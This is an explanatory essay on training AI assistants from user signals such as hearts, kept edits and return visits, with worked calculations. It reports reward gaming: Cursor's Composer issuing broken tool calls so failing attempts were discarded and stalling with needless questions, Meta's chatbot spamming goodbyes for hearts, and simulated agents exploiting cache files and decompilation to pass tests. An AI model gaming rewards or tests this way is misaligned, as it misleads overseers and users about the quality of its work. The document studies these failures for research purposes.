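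Companies track return visits anyway. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, but that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A company that repeatedly releases whichever version brings more people back is selecting for return visits, even if the training reward doesn't include them. Every update to the chat models in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) is tested live for its effect on engagement, using two main measures. "Breadth" is how regularly users engage at all, and "depth" is how much they engage, averaged only over those who do. An update that drove away casual users could therefore increase depth, so depth can mislead unless it is read alongside breadth.

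Edits seem more reliable than reactions because the user has work at stake, but they can mislead even when people check what they keep. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot coding assistant for the share of suggestions that users accept. In *The road to better completions*, the company says it realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count the characters that users accept and leave in place. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead padded its completions with comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary commentary.

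### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues give the fullest account of including such a signal in the reward of a large commercial chatbot. Their study predates Muse and is about the Meta AI chatbot, so it doesn't show how Muse learns.

They looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and connected to longer-term satisfaction. To check the connection, they tested how well hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down from new Meta AI users predicted whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days after first using it, controlling for other differences such as how many prompts they had sent on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link to retention, thumbs up a weaker one, and thumbs down a negative one. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both tap hearts and come back. In that case, a model that collects more hearts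 won't necessarily improve retention.

The team then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a message would get a heart. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and it reads up to ten turns of the conversation before the message. It was trained on a million examples, labeled 1 if the message got a heart and 0 if it didn't. A message that delighted a user who never taps hearts therefore counts as a negative example.

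Because hearts are so rare, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore added extra positive examples until hearts made up 10% of the training data. This makes learning easier but inflates the scores. If $s$ is the score and $q$ is the probability of a heart in live traffic, the correction is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{1}{111}.$$

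A score of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 111, so $q$ is about 0.9%. A message with this score would get a heart about 9 times in 1,000, rather than half the time, but that is still nine times the average. The correction keeps messages in the same order, so it makes no difference when training only needs the best of several answers, but it matters a great deal if someone reads the score as a probability or weighs it against a cost in dollars.

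P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team left that problem to a separate safety reward.

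The main training started from a much larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, and used three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both based on the judgements of expert annotators. The weight on Love was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and training moved it towards the selected one, while a KL penalty kept it close to its starting point. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

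| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The percentage gains are based on small counts. With a million prompts per version, the baseline got about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the moderate gain that runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent, while one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much more certain.

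The paper's introduction describes the increase as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. A percentage of a reward model's score has no natural meaning, but if the scores are still on their original scale, we can roughly interpret the drop using the formula for raters' choices given earlier. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not drastic loss. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

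The aggressive version hacked the reward by closing conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In one example it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. It learned this from the training data, where people often left a heart as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate one also used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both versions trained on Love asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

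If a message with "bye" really does get hearts at twice the normal rate, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, a small part of the 28% increase. The rest must have come from something else, mostly the cheerful, exclamation-heavy tone that the team noticed when they read the answers. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A filter that blocked the word "bye" would stop the embarrassing goodbyes but leave nearly all the other effects of training on hearts.

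Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one. They also suggest a better remedy, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would prevent warmth from making up for a less useful answer, which can happen with a weighted sum. The live test doesn't show whether any of this made people more satisfied, because it measured hearts, and the case for using hearts was that they correlated with retention.

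### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

A programmer has to do something with the code an agent has written, whereas giving a heart is optional. Cursor uses these responses to train Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version for serious deterioration and releases it if the results are good.

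The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on data from the same model it is adjusting, since the reward then reflects what that model does. Training for long on an older version's data can reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error, but small improvements may be enough for a company that can release several versions a day.

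Composer learned two reward hacks. To edit code, it issues tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, presumably as ordinary data cleaning. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples would then be discarded.

A simplified reward is enough to show why this paid. Let a success earn 1 and a failure −1, and let $p$ be the chance of success. An honest attempt is worth

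$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1$$

on average, while a discarded example adds nothing to training and so is worth 0. The honest attempt is worth more than 0 only if $p$ is above one half. On a task with a 30% chance of success, trying is worth −0.4 and breaking the call is worth 0. Once failure is more likely than success, the model does better by spoiling the attempt.

Training can teach a behaviour that never appears in the training data. When valid attempts at a hard task mostly fail, training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so actions that training doesn't push down, such as the broken calls, become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples with a reward of −1, which made them worse than a valid attempt with any chance of success. A booking agent could similarly learn to cause website errors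 if its developer threw out every session that ended in one.

A reward of zero for doing nothing can be appropriate when the user, unlike Composer's users, hasn't asked for anything. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use one on purpose in Tab. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward of a suggestion is positive only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it, and otherwise Tab should show nothing. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so nearly all the benefit came from fewer unwanted interruptions.

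The other hack was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't count against it. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward. It couldn't just count every question as a failure, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

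One solution is to reward a question according to how the task turns out, minus a small penalty for the interruption. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, the penalty is 0.1, and the chance of success without asking is 30%. A question that raises the chance to 80% is then worth $0.6-0.1=0.5$, compared with −0.4 for going ahead without asking. A question that changes nothing is worth −0.5, slightly less than going ahead. Asking is now valuable because the answer might help, as in the off-switch model. Under Cursor's original reward, a question had value even if the answer was useless.

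Meta's reward had the opposite effect. Training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions, although Han and colleagues counted closing offers such as "How can I help you further?" rather than requests for missing information. Neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

### Learning from the next message without a rating

Both companies reduced a user's response to a number, which discards most of what people say. "You should have checked the file first" and "this is useless" both become −1. Several newer methods are designed to use the content of the message.

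*OpenClaw-RL* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separates evaluative from directive information. After each action, a judging model reads the user's reply or a tool's output and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. This evaluative signal is available for every action the judge scores. If the reply also contains a usable correction, the judge turns it into a short hint. The agent's model then recomputes the probabilities of its original answer with the hint included, and training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. This directive signal is richer but appears less often.

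Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. When the users shared one model, the combined method took an average of 10.3 sessions to satisfy each of them from the first message onwards, compared with 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, almost the same as two systems that stored notes in memory without changing the model's parameters. The preferences were crude. The teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of feedback, for example, and the teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!". The student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, so the agent was learning to help one person deceive another, and the reward did not penalize this.

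Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues dispense with the votes. Their method, in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), relies on the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model originally gave the $i$-th token of its answer, and $p_i'$ the probability that the same model gives that token after seeing the user's next message. Both take the answer's earlier tokens as fixed. The learning signal for each token is

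$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i'}{p_i}.$$

If the reply makes the token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training makes that token rarer in similar situations. If the reply makes it more likely, training reinforces it.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds a short explanation, and the user complains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers that of the next word from 0.60 to 0.03. The signals are then about +0.1 and −3.0. Training barely changes the answer and suppresses the explanation, which a single −1 for the whole message couldn't do. If the user changes the subject instead, each word's probability barely changes, so the model learns almost nothing.

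Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations, a curated 3% of WildChat chosen because users had given feedback in them. The model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with a reference model's, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. With a random WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved a little on AlpacaEval and IFEval but got slightly worse on the hard prompts.

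A method that uses no ratings can still have a reward to game. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. A satisfied reply can therefore reinforce an answer that satisfied the user by misleading her. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. The data also has a gap much like Cursor's. The model is updated only when the user replies, so in live training it would learn nothing from an answer that ended the conversation, whether that answer solved the problem or drove her away.

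Jin and colleagues, at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, turn feedback into pairs of answers instead. When a user objects to an answer, their model rewrites it in light of the objection, and training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. For requests that drew no feedback, another version of the method summarises the user's past conversations in a short persona, generates 64 answers, and uses a reward model to pick the best and worst for that persona.

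A judging model compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, won 32.5% of the comparisons, and training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%. Training on fresh attempts, written without using the user's objection, raised it to 46.3%, so the objections themselves account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the model trained on rewrites to the starting model 72.6% of the time.

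The feedback also needed heavy filtering. When Jin and colleagues did not use reward models to discard poor rewrites and low-quality examples, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. What counted as an improvement therefore depended in large part on the reward models rather than the users.

Tencent's *Echo*, by Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), treats the user's finished work as a correction of the model's suggestion. When a programmer has moved on from a piece of code, the system extracts the version she left, trims it to a suitable length, and trains the model to suggest that version. The acceptance rate for its code suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues assume that users are responsible for the outcome and so will fix what is wrong, which is plausible for professional programmers but less so for someone whose assistant has booked a decent but overpriced flight.

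Researchers still disagree about how much a model can learn from users' replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) respond in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is at fault. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Yet a judging model that compared the two revisions tended to prefer the one written without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

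The evidence is stronger for errors the researchers planted than for real complaints. A model also judged whether each revision fixed the problem by checking it against the feedback, which favors revisions written with the feedback in view. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators agreed with these judgments at 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. For the planted errors, feedback raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%.

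They also found that only 47.9% of the real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training a shared model on that complaint may lead it to give everyone vegan recipes. The assistant should instead remember the preference only for that user.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live product than in a simulation, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas the users of a live product are trying to get something done, so each hack becomes a bug report. "If our reward truly captures what users want", they write, then raising it makes the model better by definition.

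If the reward fully captures what users want, the argument is true by definition, because hacking a reward means raising it without serving the intended objective. Composer's reward failed to meet that condition on at least two occasions. A weaker claim worth testing is that users notice cheating that the reward misses, and that the developer finds out.

GitHub's experience suggests that users can help expose a flawed measure. The company says that developers' feedback helped persuade it that the acceptance rate didn't reflect what they needed. Their own clicks had produced that rate, but they could complain about it because they had another way to reach the company. Meta's experience is evidence against relying on users to expose such flaws. Users gave the aggressive version 28% more hearts, and the research team found the needless goodbyes by reading the answers. Users' approval was also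 a poor guide to problems with the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Even Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate.

Simulations can also reveal more than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out the deleted code's function signature from it. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing part. Both attempts would have passed the tests, and a user who wanted a working feature might never have complained, but Cursor caught them with automated monitoring agents.

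Programming is also a favourable case for relying on users. Code that doesn't work tends to fail visibly, and Cursor usually gets the user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. A traveller may not see her hotel for three months, and if she paid $40 too much, she may never know. In a simulated shop, the developer knows the price of every item and can tell when the agent has passed over a better offer. For live purchases, the developer could take a random sample each week, search for the same items again straight away, and record how much users overpaid. The developer would need to keep that figure out of the reward, or the model could learn to game it too.

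## Finding what the signal leaves undecided

Behavioural signals are ambiguous because people do the same thing for different reasons. A traveller who unknowingly paid $40 too much keeps her booking, as does one who got the best price, so the log shows the same entry for both. A programmer may keep an edit because it is right, because she hasn't noticed that it's wrong, or because fixing it would take longer than living with it. Someone who opens the assistant every morning may find it useful or may have come to depend on it. A user who says nothing after an answer may be satisfied, or may have given up and done the job by hand.

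Developers still have to decide how to interpret an ambiguous signal. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that updates its model of the user from her next message. If she continues without correcting it or repeating a preference, the previous answer is treated as better, and if she uses words such as "incorrect" or "redo", it is treated as worse. The system shrinks the reward when she changes the subject, because it's less clear whether she was satisfied. This is sensible, but users also change the subject when they abandon a failed task, so the system learns little from some of its worst failures.

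### How the keep rate can rise when no edit is better

Suppose 70% of an assistant's edits are right, and users keep 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Write $c$ for the share that are right, and $k_R$ and $k_W$ for the shares of right and wrong edits that users keep. The keep rate is

$$K=c\,k_R+(1-c)\,k_W=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78,$$

and the probability that a kept edit is right is $0.63/0.78\approx0.81$. So keeping an edit is real evidence that it's right, but about one kept edit in five is still wrong.

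Now suppose training only makes the errors harder to notice, so that users keep 80% of the wrong edits. The keep rate rises to $0.63+0.24=0.87$. The edits are no better, and only 72% of the kept ones are right. The keep rate would also have been 87% if users had treated edits as before and 92.5% of edits had been right. A developer who sees only the keep rate can't tell whether the edits improved or the errors became harder to notice.

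The formula also gives the incentives. At the start, raising the share of right edits by one percentage point adds $k_R-k_W=0.4$ points to the keep rate, while raising the share of wrong edits that users keep by one point adds $1-c=0.3$. Improving accuracy therefore raises the keep rate slightly more, but hiding errors may well be easier to learn. Once users keep 80% of wrong edits, a point of accuracy adds only 0.1, so successful concealment removes most of the reward for getting edits right.

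Even the original 50% has more than one explanation. If users notice a share $n$ of the wrong edits and fix a share $f$ of those they notice, then $k_W=1-nf$. Users might notice only half of the wrong edits and fix all of those, in which case highlighting the changes would help. Or they might notice every wrong edit but fix only half, in which case an easier undo button would help.

### Why behaviour can't separate wishes from mistakes

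More data would solve this if the trouble were only that the developer had seen too few situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it goes deeper. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner $f$, which turns what she wants into what she does, biases and lapses included. Together these produce her policy:

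$$f(R)=\pi.$$

An observer sees only a person's policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by assuming the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function $R$ fits her behaviour, because if $f$ is a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, then $f(R)=\pi$.

That planner is silly, and the obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three silly explanations do very well by this measure:

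- She wants nothing, and $\pi$ is a fixed habit.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and always gets it.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of the silly explanations needs a program for $\pi$ plus a few extra lines. Running $f$ on $R$ produces $\pi$, so a short program for the pair $(f, R)$ is also a short program for $\pi$. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$, and the silly ones are close to that minimum.

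A sensible explanation probably isn't as simple, because it has to include facts about her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. This step is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved, and the result assumes a programming language in which the extra lines are few. Simplicity also has a second problem, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any sensible pair, define $f^-$ by $f^-(R)=f(-R)$. Then $f^-(-R)=f(R)=\pi$. The flipped pair is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour, but it reverses everything she wants. In the headphones case, it describes a man who hates headphones and always acts against his own wishes.

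People nonetheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable wish or a mistake, and that these can't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. The result therefore leaves a developer free to infer preferences from behaviour, provided something else goes in as well. (Whether several learned goals fit one reward is a separate problem, about the model rather than the user.)

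The formula given earlier for raters' choices assumes that people usually pick the better option and make mistakes at random. Under that assumption, an error that users miss every time will look like something they want. A developer can instead assume a particular kind of mistake, such as impatience or failure to check, and give less weight to choices made when it is likely.

It can also help to know how someone reached a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Her reasoning shows which. If she judged her chances from her cards, she expected to win and wanted the money. If she judged them from Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose and called to flatter him. For a coding assistant, the nearest equivalent might be whether the programmer opened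 the changed file before accepting the edit, although opening the file doesn't prove that she read it.

### What happens when the assistant learns people's mistakes

A developer who models users' mistakes in order to interpret their behaviour has also described how to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated this with a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre, and five that work on weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes it is

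$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_I^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her preferences, and $\Delta_I$ the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Only $\Delta_R$ affects what she gets out of watching.

A recommender that had information about both a user's preferences and her weaknesses got her to finish about 77% of the videos, but her average benefit was −2.4, on a scale where 0 is the benefit of doing something else. A recommender that chose the video she would like best got her to finish 46%, with an average benefit of about +3.

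Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it's more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. In their simulation, the recommender that began with only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but it learned her weaknesses from what she watched, and its choices drifted towards those of the recommender that knew everything. Withholding the information only delayed the harm, because the reward still caused it. An estimate of which errors a programmer tends to miss therefore belongs with the people who evaluate the assistant, not in the user model it consults before making an edit.

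### When more use means less welfare

Long sessions are ambiguous in their own way. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this ambiguity by treating each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. They assume that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones, the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann require. The paper is about social media, but the "items" that users consume in its model could equally be exchanges with an assistant.

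Each item is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ if spent elsewhere. After each item, she still has a use for another with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the impulsive self wants one more, and she carries on without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ moreishness, the quality that makes crisps hard to stop eating.

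A session then has two parts. On average she goes through $L=1/(1-q)$ items that she wants, each with a net gain of $v-W$. After that she is done, but she stays as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for more. This adds $M=p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her $W$. Her total use $T$ and welfare $U$ are, on average,

$$T=L+M,\qquad U=(v-W)L-WM.$$

The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't open the app if $U$ would be negative.

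Suppose a redesign leaves $v$ unchanged and adds $\Delta L$ wanted items and $\Delta M$ unwanted ones. Use rises if $\Delta L+\Delta M>0$. Welfare falls if

$$W\,\Delta M>(v-W)\,\Delta L.$$

With $v=3$ and $W=1$, longer sessions make her worse off if they add more than two unwanted items for every wanted one. If only moreishness changes, $\Delta L$ is zero and every extra item is a loss. The figures below are for $q=0.8$.

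| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A developer who watched only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, along this path, sessions are longest exactly when the user gains nothing.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because what is compelling may also be worth more. Let $v=3+p$ and keep the other numbers. Then

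$$\frac{dU}{dp}=\frac{1}{1-q}-\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}=5-\frac{1}{(1-p)^2},$$

which is positive until $p$ reaches about 0.55. Up to there, use and welfare rise together. Beyond it, use keeps growing and welfare falls, until at about $p=0.94$ she goes through nearly 20 items for no benefit at all.

Use can also be a poor guide to welfare when there is no impulsive self. If $p=0$, the value of each item falls from 3 to 1.5, and $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, then use doubles from 5 items to 10 while welfare halves from 10 to 5. An assistant that spread a simple booking over ten messages would have this effect. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the design that maximises use differs from the one that maximises welfare, the design that maximises use is either more moreish or holds people longer with items of lower value. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has similar value, maximising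 use does little harm.

In this model a return visit is better evidence than a long session, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. The model probably overstates how much better it is. A notification can bring someone back on impulse, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave out a feature of addiction, which is that past use changes the value of later use or of going without. A user who has stopped keeping her own calendar may return every day because the assistant has made going without it worse.

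### Who gives feedback, and who disagrees

A few users supply most of the ratings, though the calculations so far have treated all users as one person. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier research estimating that 1–3% of users click thumbs up or down. It also finds that less deliberate signals, such as mouse and eye movements, vary a lot between people and depend heavily on the length of the answer.

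Suppose 10,000 answers receive 80 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down. Perhaps 80% of the answers were good, and 1% of satisfied users clicked, compared with 8% of dissatisfied ones. Or perhaps only a third were good, and 2.4% of all users clicked. Both accounts fit the counts exactly. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) shows that many other accounts fit equally well, and narrows the range with a loose assumption about how response rates vary between topics. In simulations on a public dataset, the method's estimates of overall quality came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true value. That is much better than using the raw share of thumbs up, but an error of 13 points would be larger than the nine-point rise in the keep rate above.

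Missing feedback misleads in a similar way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual chat, even when they like it. Suppose users like 60% of each, and copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat they like. Then they like 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied chat. A reward model that treats "not copied" as "bad" will score chat lower than factual answers, even though users like both equally often.

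For each answer, the method estimates the probability that the user liked it and the probability that she would copy it if she liked it. It then counts each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked. This provably removes the bias if the estimated split is correct. But the copy rate gives only the product of the two probabilities, so a 60% chance of liking and a 50% chance of copying a liked answer produce the same 30% copy rate as 50% and 60%. The tests simulated missing feedback by hiding known labels, so they don't establish that the method finds the right split for real users.

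The type of conversation can distort ratings too. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of positive to negative signals differs greatly between types, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore score well by detecting the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer.

Even with complete feedback, averaging over people who want different things would remain a problem. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used a health coach's logs to estimate how different rules would have performed. Always using a tool, such as a web search or a data analysis, had the best average score, 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one. But it lowered estimated satisfaction by about 1.4 standard deviations for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The pilot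 had only seven users, so a subgroup may be one or two people and the size of the effect means little. Still, the rule with the best average score can be wrong for an identifiable group, and the average alone won't show this.

Discarding disagreements makes people's preferences look more uniform than they are. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three annotators judged each pair of answers. When measured against one randomly chosen annotator, a reward model's accuracy barely improved with training, staying near 59%. On the pairs where all three agreed, it rose from 67% to 71%. Unanimous pairs are the better test of whether a model has learned anything, but they leave out the cases where users want different answers.

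### Outcomes that arrive late

Which action gets the credit depends on when users give feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* found that users often skip the thumbs up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs ratings then scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question, even when the question made the good answer possible.

Measuring too early creates a different error. If an assistant signs users up for 30-day free trials that then cost $15 a month, and the developer counts complaints for only seven days, the developer will record almost no complaints even if 40% of users object when the charge appears. Training on those counts would favour actions whose harms appear after the seventh day. *CharacterFlywheel* also evaluated its live tests after a week, which may be too short to catch users who enjoy a more compelling chatbot in the first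 month and delete it in the second.

A company that retrains every few hours can't practically wait for every outcome. But it can treat recent bookings as undecided instead of successful, and track a random sample of bookings until their outcomes are known.

### Gathering evidence that separates the explanations

The most direct remedy is to ask the user whether she saw the problem before she kept the edit. Her answer separates errors she missed from errors she tolerated. But somebody has to find the problem first, since she can't report an error she doesn't know about.

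An assistant can also ask early what sort of help someone wants. In a simulation, Ozolcer and Bae gave their health coach a small bonus during the first two turns for actions that reduced its uncertainty about the type of user. Success at the user's goal rose from 93.5% to as much as 97%. Better knowledge of the user probably doesn't explain this increase, because the coach's reported accuracy at identifying the type stayed below 8%, with only four types to choose from.

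Repeated observation helps separate a lasting preference from a one-off correction. A single follow-up could be a change of topic, a factual correction or a sign of taste, according to *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026). Its method records how the model's internal state changes between its first reply and a reply after feedback, averages that change over one user's sessions, and adds the average when the model answers a new question. In tests with 40 simulated users and new topics, the best version gained about 240 Elo points, which corresponds to winning roughly 80% of comparisons with the unmodified model. One language model played the users and another judged the answers. Averaging removes only what varies between sessions, so if a user overlooks the same kind of error every time, the average will preserve the oversight as a preference.

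Later review gives the user facts she lacked when she acted. A developer could randomly sample 400 edits that programmers kept, test them further, and show the programmers the results a week later. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, enough to distinguish 81% right from 72%.

For session length, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users afterwards and comparing their satisfaction with how long they stayed. In their model, satisfaction eventually rises with length if $q$ is greater than $p$, and eventually falls if $p$ is greater. A developer can also ask users how long they had wanted to stay, since any time they stayed beyond that is an estimate of $M$. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted time, because someone who never opens the app has no time to regret.

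Randomised comparisons are most useful when the explanations predict different results. Suppose a random tenth of users must check each edit before keeping it, and that after checking they keep 90% of correct edits and 10% of wrong ones.

| What training changed | Edits that are right | Ordinary keep rate | Keep rate with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 78% | 66% |
| Errors became harder to notice | 70% | 87% | 66% |
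| More edits became right | 92.5% | 87% | 84% |

The two versions with the same ordinary keep rate are now 18 points apart. The test fails if the model hides errors well enough that the check misses them, so the check should rely on something the model doesn't control.

A holdout, in which a random group stays on the old version, can expose a faulty reward model. For version 12 of the *CharacterFlywheel* chatbot, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live comparison. Because that comparison measured engagement, it couldn't have detected a version that raised engagement and left people worse off. To separate value from dependence, a developer would have to ask a random group to stop using the assistant for a while and measure how they fare. Kleinberg and colleagues cite similar social media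 experiments, in which people who stopped didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

Combining signals helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose an automated test passes 95% of right edits and 30% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the users', an edit that passes the test and is kept by the user is right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for kept edits overall. If users instead keep every wrong edit that the test passes, the figure is only 87%.

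Language models that grade other models' answers may overlap with them in this way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a large model choose between a smaller model's successful and failed corrections. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time on errors it needed a user's feedback to fix. The user's feedback adds most on the second kind of error, where the model's judgement was weaker.

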